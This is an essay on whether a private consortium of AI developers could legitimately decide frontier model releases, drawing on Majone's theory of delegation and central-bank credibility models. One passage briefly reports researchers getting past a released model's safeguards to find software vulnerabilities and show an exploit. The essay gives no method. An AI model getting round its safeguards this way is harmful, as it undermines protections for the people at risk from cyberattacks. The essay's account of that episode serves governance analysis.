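# Independent central banks and drug regulators as a precedent for private bodies that decide on frontier AI releases

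## Unelected gatekeepers, public and private

Democracies give considerable public power to unelected officials. Central banks set interest rates and drug regulators decide whether a medicine may be sold, and politicians have chosen to stay out of the individual decisions. Political scientists call these bodies non-majoritarian institutions, because their authority does not come from winning a majority of votes, and since the 1990s have developed a theory of why democracies create them and when doing so is justified.

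AI developers now face decisions of comparable weight. When a company has trained a new frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of what AI can do, someone has to decide whether, when and to whom to release it. Whoever can decide this in practice is the release gatekeeper. One possible gatekeeper is a consortium, a group of developers that agree to decide on releases jointly, with no law giving them that power. It would outwardly resemble a central bank or a drug regulator, as a body of unelected experts with a veto over something that affects everyone. The justification for those older institutions could therefore be used to defend a consortium too, and the theory behind it is specific enough to check whether it applies.

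### What makes an institution non-majoritarian

The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone popularised the term, which he applied to regulatory agencies. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, describes institutions that "fulfil public functions" without being "directly accountable to the voters or to their elected representatives". Later scholars tend to quote a narrower definition from Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, which confines the term to "governmental entities" that hold and use their own grant of specialised public authority, and that are "neither directly elected by the people, nor directly managed by elected officials". An ordinary department of a ministry does not meet this definition, because a minister runs it.

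The European Central Bank clearly qualifies. In July 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, said that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the financial markets calmed at once. Bovens and Schillemans (2020), in *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation*, call Draghi the most powerful man in the European Union of that decade, though no voter had chosen him and he answered to no parliament. They also include the US Food and Drug Administration, as a body that assesses risks to the public. Courts qualify too. The European Court of Justice reviews whether national parliaments and governments have followed European law, and it can rule against the states that set it up.

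Political scientists distinguish three kinds of legitimacy that can entitle an institution to obedience. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation, throughput legitimacy from the quality of the procedure, and output legitimacy from good results. Unelected, or "non-majoritarian", institutions have little input legitimacy by design. Bovens and Schillemans argue that they rely partly on impartial, lawful and technically sound procedures, and most of all on results.

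That vocabulary does not immediately exclude a private body, since a group of companies could in principle run sound procedures and get good results, but the definitions are narrower. Majone's phrase, read alone, might cover a consortium, although the regulators he has in mind are usually created by statute. Thatcher and Stone Sweet deliberately leave private systems of governance, such as that of the modern corporation, out of their study. Yet they define delegation as an authoritative decision, in public law, that moves policy-making power away from representative organs to an institution "whether public or private". Under that definition, a privately owned body can receive public power, but only if a public act delegates it.

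### What a release decision involves

The decision starts with evaluators measuring what a model can do in fields where it could help someone cause great harm, chiefly cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The developer then chooses safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, looks for patterns of misuse, and adds classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look harmful. Finally, it decides whether to keep the model in-house, give it to a limited set of vetted users, or open it to everybody.

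These choices depend on one another, as two models that the American developer Anthropic released on June 9, 2026 show. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The company gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. To make the public release possible, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones got through. Testing cannot determine how wide this safety margin should be. Someone has to judge how much inconvenience to programmers is acceptable for a given amount of protection from attackers, and the gatekeeper's expertise only partly covers that judgement.

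Some releases also cannot be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. But a developer may publish the weights, the trained parameters that contain what the model has learned, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that nobody can withdraw the model after that.

### Why anyone wants a joint decision

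If several developers have each built a model with the same dangerous ability, and each decides alone whether to release it, the outcome depends on whichever developer is most optimistic about the risk, however careful the rest are. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Honest error is enough to cause it, without greed or recklessness, because the more developers judge independently, the more chances there are for one to underestimate the risk and release.

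Take six developers and a model that really is dangerous. Each has a probability of 0.1 of wrongly judging it safe, and their judgements are independent. All six get it right with probability 0.9^6, or about 0.53, so the chance that at least one releases is

1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47.

Now let the same six developers, with the same tests and the same fallibility, release only if at least four of them agree. The chance that four, five or six go wrong together is

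15 × 0.1^4 × 0.9^2 + 6 × 0.1^5 × 0.9 + 0.1^6 ≈ 0.0013.

The voting rule reduces the risk from about 47% to about 0.13%, but it will sometimes hold back a safe model. If each developer also has a 0.1 chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, three such mistakes are enough to block it, which happens about 1.6% of the time. This seems a small drawback when a model could do catastrophic harm.

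The assumption that developers err independently is doubtful, because they read the same research and run similar tests. A danger that one team's evaluations miss may escape the others for the same reason. If all six always erred together, the chance of a bad release would be 10% with or without a vote. If they shared a single verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, the four-of-six rule would fail about 5% of the time, some forty times as often as if they always judged independently. It would still beat unilateral action, which would fail about 28% of the time, but by a much smaller margin than with full independence.

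Shared incentives are a separate problem. Every developer earns money by releasing models, so commercial pressure pushes all their errors towards approval. If that pressure raised each developer's error rate from 0.1 to 0.3, the vote would let a dangerous model through about 7% of the time, even if their judgements were otherwise independent. The arithmetic is therefore a strong argument for a joint decision, but a weaker one for letting these developers make it. It also applies only to developers who take part. An outsider can defeat a vote against release by releasing an equivalent model, and if it publishes the weights, nobody can reverse the release.

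Competition supplies a further motive. In July 2026 staff of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter on the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarised their argument that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer that everyone wait, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. The letter was about research rather than releases, but a company deciding whether to release a model faces the same pressure. A binding agreement would help with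 this even if every developer judged the risks perfectly.

### Four possible gatekeepers

The consortium is one of four possible arrangements for deciding whether to release a frontier AI model. They differ mainly in where the power to decide comes from and who can overrule the decision.

| Gatekeeper | Source of its power | Who can overrule it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single company | It owns the model | Its owners, or a government that finds some general law to use | Anthropic, on its own models |
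| A consortium without legal powers | The members' agreement | The members, who can also leave | None yet for AI releases |
| An industry body under government supervision | Law, together with the body's own rules | The supervising agency | FINRA, which polices US securities brokers |
| A government agency | A statute | The legislature and the courts | The US Food and Drug Administration |

The supervised and governmental arrangements both have prominent backers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, and Amodei has proposed a federal agency able to block releases.

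A consortium and a FINRA-like body can have the same companies paying the fees and the same engineers running the tests, but an official outside the industry can set aside the FINRA-like body's decisions. No such official can overrule a consortium, so a member of the public who objects to its decision has nobody to complain to, although a member company can leave.

### Who decides in the United States

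In April 2026, Anthropic alone decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview, its model able to find and exploit software flaws that the software's makers had not discovered. It restricted access to a handful of critical-infrastructure providers under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Just Security argued that the choice was reasonable but the situation was alarming, because no regulator had the authority to demand restraint and no government could have stopped a less careful company. California and New York had passed laws on frontier AI, but these required developers to disclose information and gave no regulator the power to halt a deployment.

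On June 2, 2026, the White House gave the federal government a limited role in frontier AI releases through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency determines which systems count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of cyber capability. The order told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The same section expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. In July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) described negotiations over benchmarks, timelines and who should get access at home and abroad. The standards under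 discussion were still voluntary, as were the commitments in the White House accord that followed in September.

Ten days after the order, the government did require a licence, by another route. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice addressed to a single company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter, dated June 12, required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even its own employees. The rule was formally about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5's general release.

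A report by Amazon researchers triggered the controls. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. These findings deserve some caution because Anthropic was assessing its own product. If they are right, the government had withdrawn a model for an ability that other models on the market already had, which shows the weakness of acting on one company at a time. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government approved renewed Mythos 5 access for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. DW reported that in the same period OpenAI was asked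 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The claim that no government could stop a release held for about two months. The government then improvised a veto from a trade law, and the veto worked as a total ban partly by accident. Companies still make the day-to-day decisions about releases. In September, Anthropic put its next version, Fable 5.1, on general sale and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

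### The nearest things to a consortium

The leading developers have a common organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. None of these tasks includes approving or refusing a release. Member firms fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on its board.

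The Frontier Model Forum's work does bear on release decisions. In March 2025 it announced an information-sharing agreement, and late in 2026 it published a common method for rating jailbreaks, the techniques by which users get round a model's safeguards. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposes scoring a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily someone could discover it. These criteria closely match those Anthropic had proposed in June, when it complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all endorsed the framework, and the Forum is taking public comments until December 21, 2026. A shared scale would be useful to a consortium that voted on releases, but it would also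 make the voters' errors more alike, because they would all underrate any danger that the scale underrates. For now, each company decides for itself how to respond to a high score.

OpenAI has suggested going further. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They propose limits that change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI labs to agree on these limits among themselves. They point to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

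Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but the firmness of an evolving limit depends on who is entitled to change it. Somebody would have to decide whether a given model had reached a threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. If the labs kept both decisions to themselves, they would have formed a consortium with power over more than releases, since a cap on capability takes effect before there is a finished model to release.

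No consortium of this kind exists yet, and its defenders would need to explain why anyone outside it should accept its decisions. The theory of delegation is a natural starting point. In Thatcher and Stone Sweet's version, elected officials first hold a power and then hand part of it to an agent, on terms they set and may tighten. They do so to make promises believable, draw on expertise, make rules more efficiently, or avoid blame. AI developers have expertise, but their power over releases comes from owning the models. When they pool that power, the group receives it from the companies rather than from the public. This leaves the narrower question of which premises of the case for delegation a consortium satisfies.

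## Majone's case for delegating power to unelected experts

Majone's argument starts from a weakness of elected governments, and experts come into it only as part of the remedy. He wrote in the 1990s, when Western European states were selling their electricity, telephone and water companies and setting up regulators to supervise the new private owners. Governments that had once controlled these industries by owning them were now giving up the power to make the detailed rules as well. Majone (1996), in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility*, announced his thesis in the subtitle, that democracies need non-majoritarian institutions, and he developed it in papers up to 2001. The argument has five premises:

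1. An elected government holds power for a limited time.
2. No majority can bind the majority that follows it.
3. Long-term policies therefore lack credibility, because the people whose cooperation they need expect a later government to abandon them.
4. A body outside the chain of political command can supply the missing credibility.
5. Such a body is legitimate if its task is narrow and it has to account for how it carries it out.

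Premises 1 to 4 explain why a government gains by delegating, and premise 5 states when delegating is legitimate. A reader could accept the first four and still think delegation undemocratic, so the justification depends on premise 5.

Majone draws on the political scientist Juan Linz, who described democracy as government pro tempore, or for the time being. The time limit protects citizens from whoever won the last election. It also gives politicians little reason to work on policies whose benefits will arrive after the next election, and a rival who wins can repeal a policy before it has had any effect. Governments can partly make up for this with coercion, since people obey a law while it is in force even if they doubt it will last. But a government cannot coerce foreign investors, and much modern domestic regulation works only if millions of people and thousands of organisations change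 their behaviour because they expect the rules to last.

Majone's main example is the public utility. A power station is expensive to build and nearly worthless for any other purpose, and its customers are also voters. Suppose a company spends €1 billion on a station that costs €20 million a year to run, and needs revenue of €100 million a year to cover those costs and repay its investors. Before construction, a government that wants the station will promise prices high enough to bring in €100 million. Afterwards, the government can win votes by cutting prices until revenue falls to €30 million. The company will keep generating, because it still earns €10 million more than its running costs and cannot move the station. He describes this as expropriating the utility's sunk costs, the money it has already spent and cannot recover. Investors expect this, so they build too little or nothing unless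 something stops the government from breaking its promise.

American cities seem to have had this problem. They regulated their own utilities through the nineteenth century. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty states created utility commissions. Some economic historians, whom Majone follows, think the states did this to stop cities from imposing terms so harsh that nobody would invest again.

In the utilities case the regulator protects companies from politicians, whereas people who want a gatekeeper for AI releases mostly want to protect the public from a developer that releases too early. Majone's logic can be adapted to this case, because a developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model also becomes harder to keep once the model is finished and rivals are selling theirs. But a body that the companies control seems poorly suited to guarantee the companies' own promises.

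Majone's example from European environmental policy is closer to a consortium. Suppose several states agree to impose heavy fines on industrial polluters. Enforcement takes judgement, and each state's regulator is tempted to be lenient with domestic firms. The other states cannot easily tell leniency from an honest difference of opinion, so none of them fully trusts the agreement. Majone thinks stringent rules are more credible if the states delegate them to the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose ability to monitor is limited but better than theirs. AI developers that agreed on a common release standard, but each tested their own models against it, would face the same problem.

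### Why expertise is not enough

Majone weighs four explanations of why politicians delegate power. The oldest is that specialists can design detailed policies and adapt them to changing conditions, while politicians cannot. Majone replies that elected politicians write very detailed tax laws even though taxation is highly technical, and that parliamentary committees and ministries routinely use consultants and their own specialists when they lack knowledge. The need for expertise therefore explains why politicians would ask experts for advice, but not why they would let experts decide.

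This is a problem for the usual argument for letting AI developers decide on releases, which is that they understand the models best. A defender could answer that this expertise is harder to hire than tax expertise, because so much of it is concentrated in a few companies. That may well be true, but governments can do some testing themselves. The White House order of June 2026 relies on classified government tests to determine which models it covers. Even if developers always knew more, officials would only be obliged to hear their evidence, not to let them weigh it against everyone else's interests and make the decision.

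A more sophisticated explanation is that delegation reduces the time and effort legislators need to make decisions. Their time is limited, and the more exactly they spell out a law, the clearer it becomes who will gain and who will lose, which makes agreement harder. They can avoid both problems by passing a general law and leaving the details to an agency.

A less flattering explanation is that legislators delegate to avoid blame. The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued that legislators who delegate broadly can avoid responsibility for the results, or at least disguise it. But he also recognized that broad delegation makes the eventual rules less predictable, so a cautious legislator should prefer to delegate narrowly.

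Majone grants that both explanations have merit but argues that neither can account for the timing. European governments seldom delegated to independent bodies in the past and now do so often, although legislators have presumably always been busy and averse to blame. He thinks the need for credibility grew as economies became more dependent on one another and regulation replaced public ownership. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because public policy also became more complex over the same period, as Majone himself says, and that would also have made decisions more demanding for legislators.

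A better reason to single out credibility is that it is the only one of the four aims that requires real independence. A parliament short of time or knowledge can leave the details to a ministry it controls, and one looking for someone to blame needs only the appearance of distance. But a parliament that wants others to believe a policy will survive the next election needs a body that can refuse its demands. Majone still counts expertise, flexibility and the chance to hold public hearings among an agency's advantages, but the reason to make it independent is credibility.

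### Agents and fiduciaries

Most research on delegation treats the body that receives power as an agent carrying out the wishes of a principal. The agent may have its own aims and usually knows more about the work, so the principal faces what economists call agency costs. Majone lists the costs of choosing the agent, monitoring its performance, and setting rewards and punishments, plus any remaining difference between the policy the principal enacted and the one the agent carries out.

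An agent who must follow a minister's instructions can save the minister time, but cannot make the minister's promises more believable, because an investor who distrusts the minister has no better reason to trust the agent. For credibility, a government needs a fiduciary, to whom it gives the power outright and who is meant to use it even against the government's later wishes. *Two Logics of Delegation* (Majone, 2001) is the paper most closely associated with this contrast between delegating for efficiency and delegating for credibility. In *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, Majone (2001) argues that the fiduciary principle should be central to how non-majoritarian institutions are governed.

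The idea comes from trust law, in which a settlor sets up a trust and writes its rules, and a trustee administers it for the beneficiaries. In *A Theory of Trustees, and Other Thoughts*, the economist Rasmusen (1998) argued that independent central bankers and judges are better understood as trustees than as agents. He thought that pride, policy, place and power often motivate such people more than money does. A consortium of AI developers fits this model poorly, because the companies would be both settlor and trustee, the public would be at best a beneficiary, and the companies are motivated partly by money.

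A principal who wants an agent looks for someone with similar preferences, but one who wants a fiduciary may do better with someone who disagrees. Majone (2000), in *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation*, takes this point from the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who had shown how a government can make a promise of low inflation credible by appointing a central banker more averse to inflation than itself. Majone extends it to regulators. Governments usually pick the head of an agency partly for a personal commitment to the environment, competition or consumers, so agency heads tend to care more about the agency's legal objectives than the government or the average voter does.

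Delegating to a fiduciary instead of an ordinary agent also changes what counts as an agency cost. If a minister tells an agent to keep electricity prices down and the agent lets them rise, that is an agency cost. But if a government appoints a fiduciary to keep prices high enough for investors, and the fiduciary refuses a popular cut before an election, the fiduciary is doing its job. The agency cost arises when it departs from that job, for instance by letting the company charge whatever it likes. Controls are therefore worth having if they hold the fiduciary to its original task, but forcing it to follow the government's current wishes would defeat the purpose of appointing it.

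Both kinds of delegation also involve a loss of legitimacy. Majone writes that elected politicians can transfer their powers to an independent body but "cannot transfer their own legitimacy", and he thinks this loss can be the most important agency cost. It must matter more when the delegate is a fiduciary, because voters can no longer change the decision simply by changing the minister.

The economist Bennett McCallum objected to the idea that an independent body can supply credibility (premise 4). A government able to break a promise about prices can also break its promise to leave the regulator alone, so delegation may only move the problem. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, examined this objection with a model in which the government finds it no easier to bind itself to a delegation than to a specific policy. In the model, McCallum is right if the best policy is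 known and fixed in advance, since the government could then write it into law. Delegation does help when the government needs flexibility as well as credibility. Decisions about AI releases seem to belong in that category, because nobody can specify today the right verdict on a model that does not yet exist.

Majone's defence relies more on law and publicity. In the 2000 paper he argues that independence should have a legal basis, because without one people will doubt that an agency can resist political pressure. He gives the example of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, whose figures helped to determine which countries could join the euro. Eurostat was part of the European Commission and answered to one of its members, and even insiders thought its decisions were sometimes political. A government can change a law, but doing so takes time and happens in public, which is often enough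 to deter a government that would have been willing to apply pressure in private.

### Holding an independent body to account

Premise 5, that a narrow task and accountability make an independent body legitimate, depends on what accountability involves. Majone's papers of 1998 and 2000 set out these conditions:

- The body has clear and limited objectives, laid down by law, so that others can judge it by its results.
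- It gives reasons for its decisions.
- It follows known procedures, which give the public a chance to take part.
- Courts can review whether it has kept to the legislature's instructions.
- Elected politicians appoint its leaders, supervise its work and budget, and can overrule it by an open procedure.
- Its experts are subject to professional standards, through peer review and their reputation among other specialists.

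In Majone's account, elected politicians design the body when they create it. They choose how much power it has, what form it takes, and whether the government pays for it or it sells its services. One of the forms he mentions is a self-regulatory organisation, so his scheme has room for an industry body, as long as elected politicians set its terms.

Majone considers the duty to give reasons the simplest and most effective of the conditions, because several of the others depend on it. A court cannot review a decision, and an outside scientist cannot criticise it, unless the agency has explained it. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required little more than a concise statement of a rule's basis and purpose, but federal judges came to demand elaborate records and findings. By contrast, according to the economist Cento Veljanovski, whom Majone quotes, English administrative law gave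 regulators an incentive to state no clear criteria and no reasons, because the courts then had nothing to review.

Majone also argues that procedural rules have fewer drawbacks than direct oversight. Politicians who hold hearings and impose penalties know less than the agency they supervise. Punishing the agency publicly may also make voters doubt the competence of the politicians who set it up, and it distracts the staff from their work. If an agency must instead announce a proposed rule and invite comments, it cannot surprise politicians with a final decision, and they hear from the affected groups in time to intervene. The legislature can also write the procedures so that particular groups, such as environmentalists or small firms, always take part. This preserves some of the influence of the coalition that created the agency long after that coalition has broken up.

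Majone wants politicians to be able to overrule an agency, but neither too easily nor with too much difficulty. A decision about a merger or a pollutant may affect jobs or industry far outside the agency's field, and he thinks only elected politicians should settle such conflicts of value. His model is the German Cartel Office, which polices competition. If it forbids a merger, the firms can apply to the economics minister, who must weigh the office's judgement against the advantages for the whole economy and obtain the opinion of a separate Monopoly Commission. One minister overruled the office to let Daimler-Benz take over the aerospace company MBB, but ministers rarely do this because the public can see it. The European Central Bank is too difficult to overrule by this standard, since governments can change its status only by a treaty amendment to which every member state agrees. Majone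 accepts that such strong independence was partly justified, but thinks the bank's founders could have designed better accountability.

The condition about professional standards rests on a less formal pressure, the desire for a good reputation among peers. When the EU set up its medicines agency in the 1990s, national authorities supplied the members of its scientific committees, on renewable three-year terms. In Majone's account, the members became more independent of national interests although national authorities had chosen them, because they now wanted an international reputation for good scientific work and were competing with bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration. He uses the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's distinction between "locals", who look to their own organisation for approval, and "cosmopolitans", who look to their profession and so find it easier to defy a superior.

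Delegating decisions to experts helps only if people know who made the decision. In a talk to officials that the European Commission recorded, Majone criticised having scientists assess a risk and politicians decide how to respond. The scientists' discretionary choices largely determine the politicians' decision, and the Commission lacked the expertise to judge those choices, so it was unclear who would take responsibility if something went wrong. He preferred a single agency head who answers for the whole process.

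Majone claims that independence and accountability can reinforce each other, whereas critics of independent agencies tend to assume that every gain in independence reduces accountability. An agency that has one clear task and publishes the reasons for its decisions can more easily refuse a minister who wants a favour, because it would have to explain in public why it had departed from its own criteria. If a minister can overrule the agency only in public, voters also know whom to blame for the result.

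Majone supports his claim by comparing the United States with Europe. American agencies were more independent than European ones and had stricter duties to explain themselves. British regulators were technically accountable to Parliament, but they had little structured supervision, and ministers could pressure them out of public view. The first head of the National Rivers Authority, which regulated water pollution, resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's own constituency. These cases make it plausible that independence and accountability can go together, but they don't show that one produces the other. The European Central Bank, one of Majone's own examples, is very independent but only weakly accountable, so his claim is best read as one about what good design can achieve.

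### Two tests of the argument

Majone supported his explanation mostly with examples. Two political scientists tested parts of it more systematically in 2002. Both asked why and how governments delegate, so their work bears more on the premises about credibility than on the question of legitimacy.

Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, measured the legal independence of 33 regulators. They covered electricity, telecommunications, financial markets, food safety and pharmaceuticals in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Gilardi sent agency officials a questionnaire about 21 features, including who appoints the head, who controls the budget and who can overturn a decision. He scored each answer between 0 and 1. For example, a regulator got 1 if nobody could dismiss its head and 0 if the appointer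 could do so at will. He grouped the items under five headings and averaged them. The Belgian and Italian electricity regulators scored 0.75 overall, and German electricity, which a ministry regulated directly, scored 0.

If governments delegate to gain credibility, independence should be greatest where they most need to reassure investors. Gilardi therefore expected high independence scores in markets that governments had recently opened to competition, and in countries with a lot of foreign trade and investment. He also counted each country's veto players, the political actors who must agree to a change of policy. Having many veto players already makes policy hard to reverse, so delegation may be less necessary. But research on central banks had suggested that countries with many veto players delegate more, because independence is more valuable where it is hard to take back. Gilardi was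 prepared to accept either result, which made this part of the test easier to pass.

Regulators of newly opened markets were indeed more independent. A rise of one standard deviation in market opening went with a rise of 0.40 standard deviations in independence (a standardised coefficient of 0.40). More veto players went with less independence, with a coefficient of −0.33. Together the two factors explained about a fifth of the variation. Exposure to foreign trade and investment made no detectable difference, which counts against Majone's view that growing interdependence was one reason governments delegated more.

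The model fit better when Gilardi compared all economic regulation (electricity, telecommunications and finance) with the regulation of food and medicines. The coefficient for economic regulation was 0.58, and the model explained about 40% of the variation. This supports premises 3 and 4, that governments lack credibility and delegate to obtain it, in sectors where investors need reassurance. Majone had argued that governments have the same problem in social regulation, which deals with matters such as health and safety, but Gilardi concluded that Majone was wrong about this. Deciding whether an AI model is safe to release would be social regulation, so the credibility argument is weakest in the field that most resembles AI releases. Practice still varied widely in that field, where the British medicines regulator scored 0.70 and the German one 0.21.

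Gilardi's final model is less favourable to Majone than Gilardi believed. If veto players can substitute for delegation, they should reduce independence most in economic regulation, where credibility matters most. Gilardi added an interaction term between veto players and economic regulation, found a positive coefficient of 0.29, and interpreted it as support for the credibility argument. A positive sign here would usually mean that veto players reduce independence less in economic regulation than in food and medicines, which is the reverse of what the argument predicts. The main result about economic regulation is more robust, and it survived the removal of the two most unusual cases. One rival explanation for it is that a government that expects to lose office may create an independent agency to protect its policies from its successor, even if no investor needs reassuring. Gilardi (2007)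 included this kind of political uncertainty in a later comparison of regulators with central banks.

Franchino (2002), in *Efficiency or Credibility?*, tested the distinction between the two logics of delegation. He examined 601 provisions of EU secondary legislation, the laws that the EU's institutions make under its treaties, and devised a method for telling whether powers were given to the European Commission for efficiency or credibility. He then correlated these powers with the legal constraints attached to them and found, to his surprise, that credibility-based powers generally came with more constraints. On a simple reading of the fiduciary idea, they should come with fewer, because a government seeking credibility should leave its delegate alone.

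Constraints that made it easier for national authorities to control the Commission, by contrast, were more likely to accompany delegation for efficiency. This fits the distinction between agent and fiduciary, since such controls keep a delegate close to its principals' current wishes. Together, the two findings suggest that lawmakers who wanted credibility limited member states' control over the Commission but placed other legal limits on it. The evidence is correlational and depends on Franchino having classified the motives correctly. Still, it fits premise 5, that independence is acceptable when it comes with a narrow task and a duty to account, and it doesn't support the argument that a consortium should be free of legal constraints because it needs independence.

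## Central banks and the problem of keeping a promise

Monetary economics has a more exact version of Majone's argument about credibility. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that picks the best policy at each moment can end up worse off than one that sticks to a rule. This holds even if everyone agrees on the aims and the government knows exactly what its actions will do. Economists call the problem time inconsistency, because the best policy to announce is no longer the best to carry out when the time comes. Robert Barro and David Gordon applied it to inflation in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981) and then in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983).

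### Why a well-meaning government inflates

Employers and workers settle wages in advance, on the basis of the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour turns out cheaper than planned, and firms hire and produce more. Inflation therefore raises output only when it takes people by surprise:

y = yₙ + a(π − πᵉ)

Here y is output, yₙ is the natural level to which output returns when nobody is surprised, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a measures how strongly a surprise raises output. The government dislikes inflation but would also like output to be higher than its natural level by an amount k. It chooses π to minimise the loss

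π² + b(y − yₙ − k)²

where b is the weight it gives to output. Wanting extra output need not be irresponsible. Barro and Gordon point out that income taxes and unemployment benefits can keep production below the level that citizens themselves would prefer, and they assume that the policymaker shares the preferences of a typical citizen. The trouble in the model does not come from selfish politicians.

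By the time the government acts, people have already formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. Substituting the first equation into the loss and setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives

π = ab(aπᵉ + k) / (1 + a²b).

Take a = 1, b = 0.5 and k = 4, with everything in percentage points. If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government's best choice is to break it and inflate by 1.33. People who have learned this will expect 1.33 next time, and the government will then choose 1.78. If they expect 1.78, it will choose 1.93. The process stops when expected and actual inflation are equal, and setting πᵉ = π in the formula gives

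π = abk = 2.

At 2% inflation nobody is surprised, so output is back at its natural level and the government has gained nothing. The loss is 2² + 0.5 × 4² = 12. If the government could have made a believable promise of zero inflation, output would have been the same and the loss only 8.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above natural level | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
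| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| People believe the promise and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| No promise is believable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| A conservative banker decides (b = 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 8.16 |

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Time Inconsistency and the Inflation Bias* (2014) derive the same ranking of the first three outcomes from nearly the same equations. The best of these requires fooling people, which cannot work for long, and trying to reach it leads to the worst of the three for everyone.

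Concern for its reputation could give the government a reason to keep its promise. In this example, breaking the promise reduces the government's loss by 8 − 5.33 = 2.67 this year. If people respond by expecting 2% inflation next year, its loss that year is 12 instead of 8. It will therefore keep its promise if it values next year at least two-thirds as much as this year. Barro and Gordon use a slightly different loss function, under which the gain from cheating always exceeds a one-year punishment. The lowest inflation the government can credibly promise then lies between zero and the rate it would choose with no promise. In both versions, reputation is less effective the more impatient the government is. It is also weakest in emergencies, because a recession increases the benefit of surprise inflation and a war makes the government care less about the future.

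### Appointing someone who disagrees with you

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who is more averse to inflation than society is, a remedy Majone later extended to regulators. In the model, such a banker gives output a smaller weight, say b = 0.1 instead of 0.5, and so chooses inflation of 1 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Measured by society's preferences, the loss is 0.4² + 8 = 8.16, nearly as low as under a perfectly credible promise.

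The drawback is that a conservative banker does less to soften unexpected shocks. Suppose an oil shock would cut output by 3 if the central bank did nothing, and the bank can react after people have settled their wages. A policymaker with society's preferences lets inflation rise by an extra point, which limits the fall in output to 2. The conservative banker allows only about 0.27 extra points, and output falls by 2.73. If shocks of this size, up or down, arrived every year, the average loss would be 15 without the conservative banker and about 11.95 with one, so the appointment would still be worthwhile. That would change if the typical shock exceeded about 6.6. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but not infinite weight.

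A simpler argument for independence rests on timing and doesn't require policymakers to surprise anybody. McCallum (2010) observes in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* that when a central bank eases policy, output and employment start to rise within two or three months, while inflation follows only after a year or two. An impatient policymaker will therefore ease too much. AI releases have the same gap in timing, since the revenue starts at once and the harm may come much later.

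### Does independence lower inflation?

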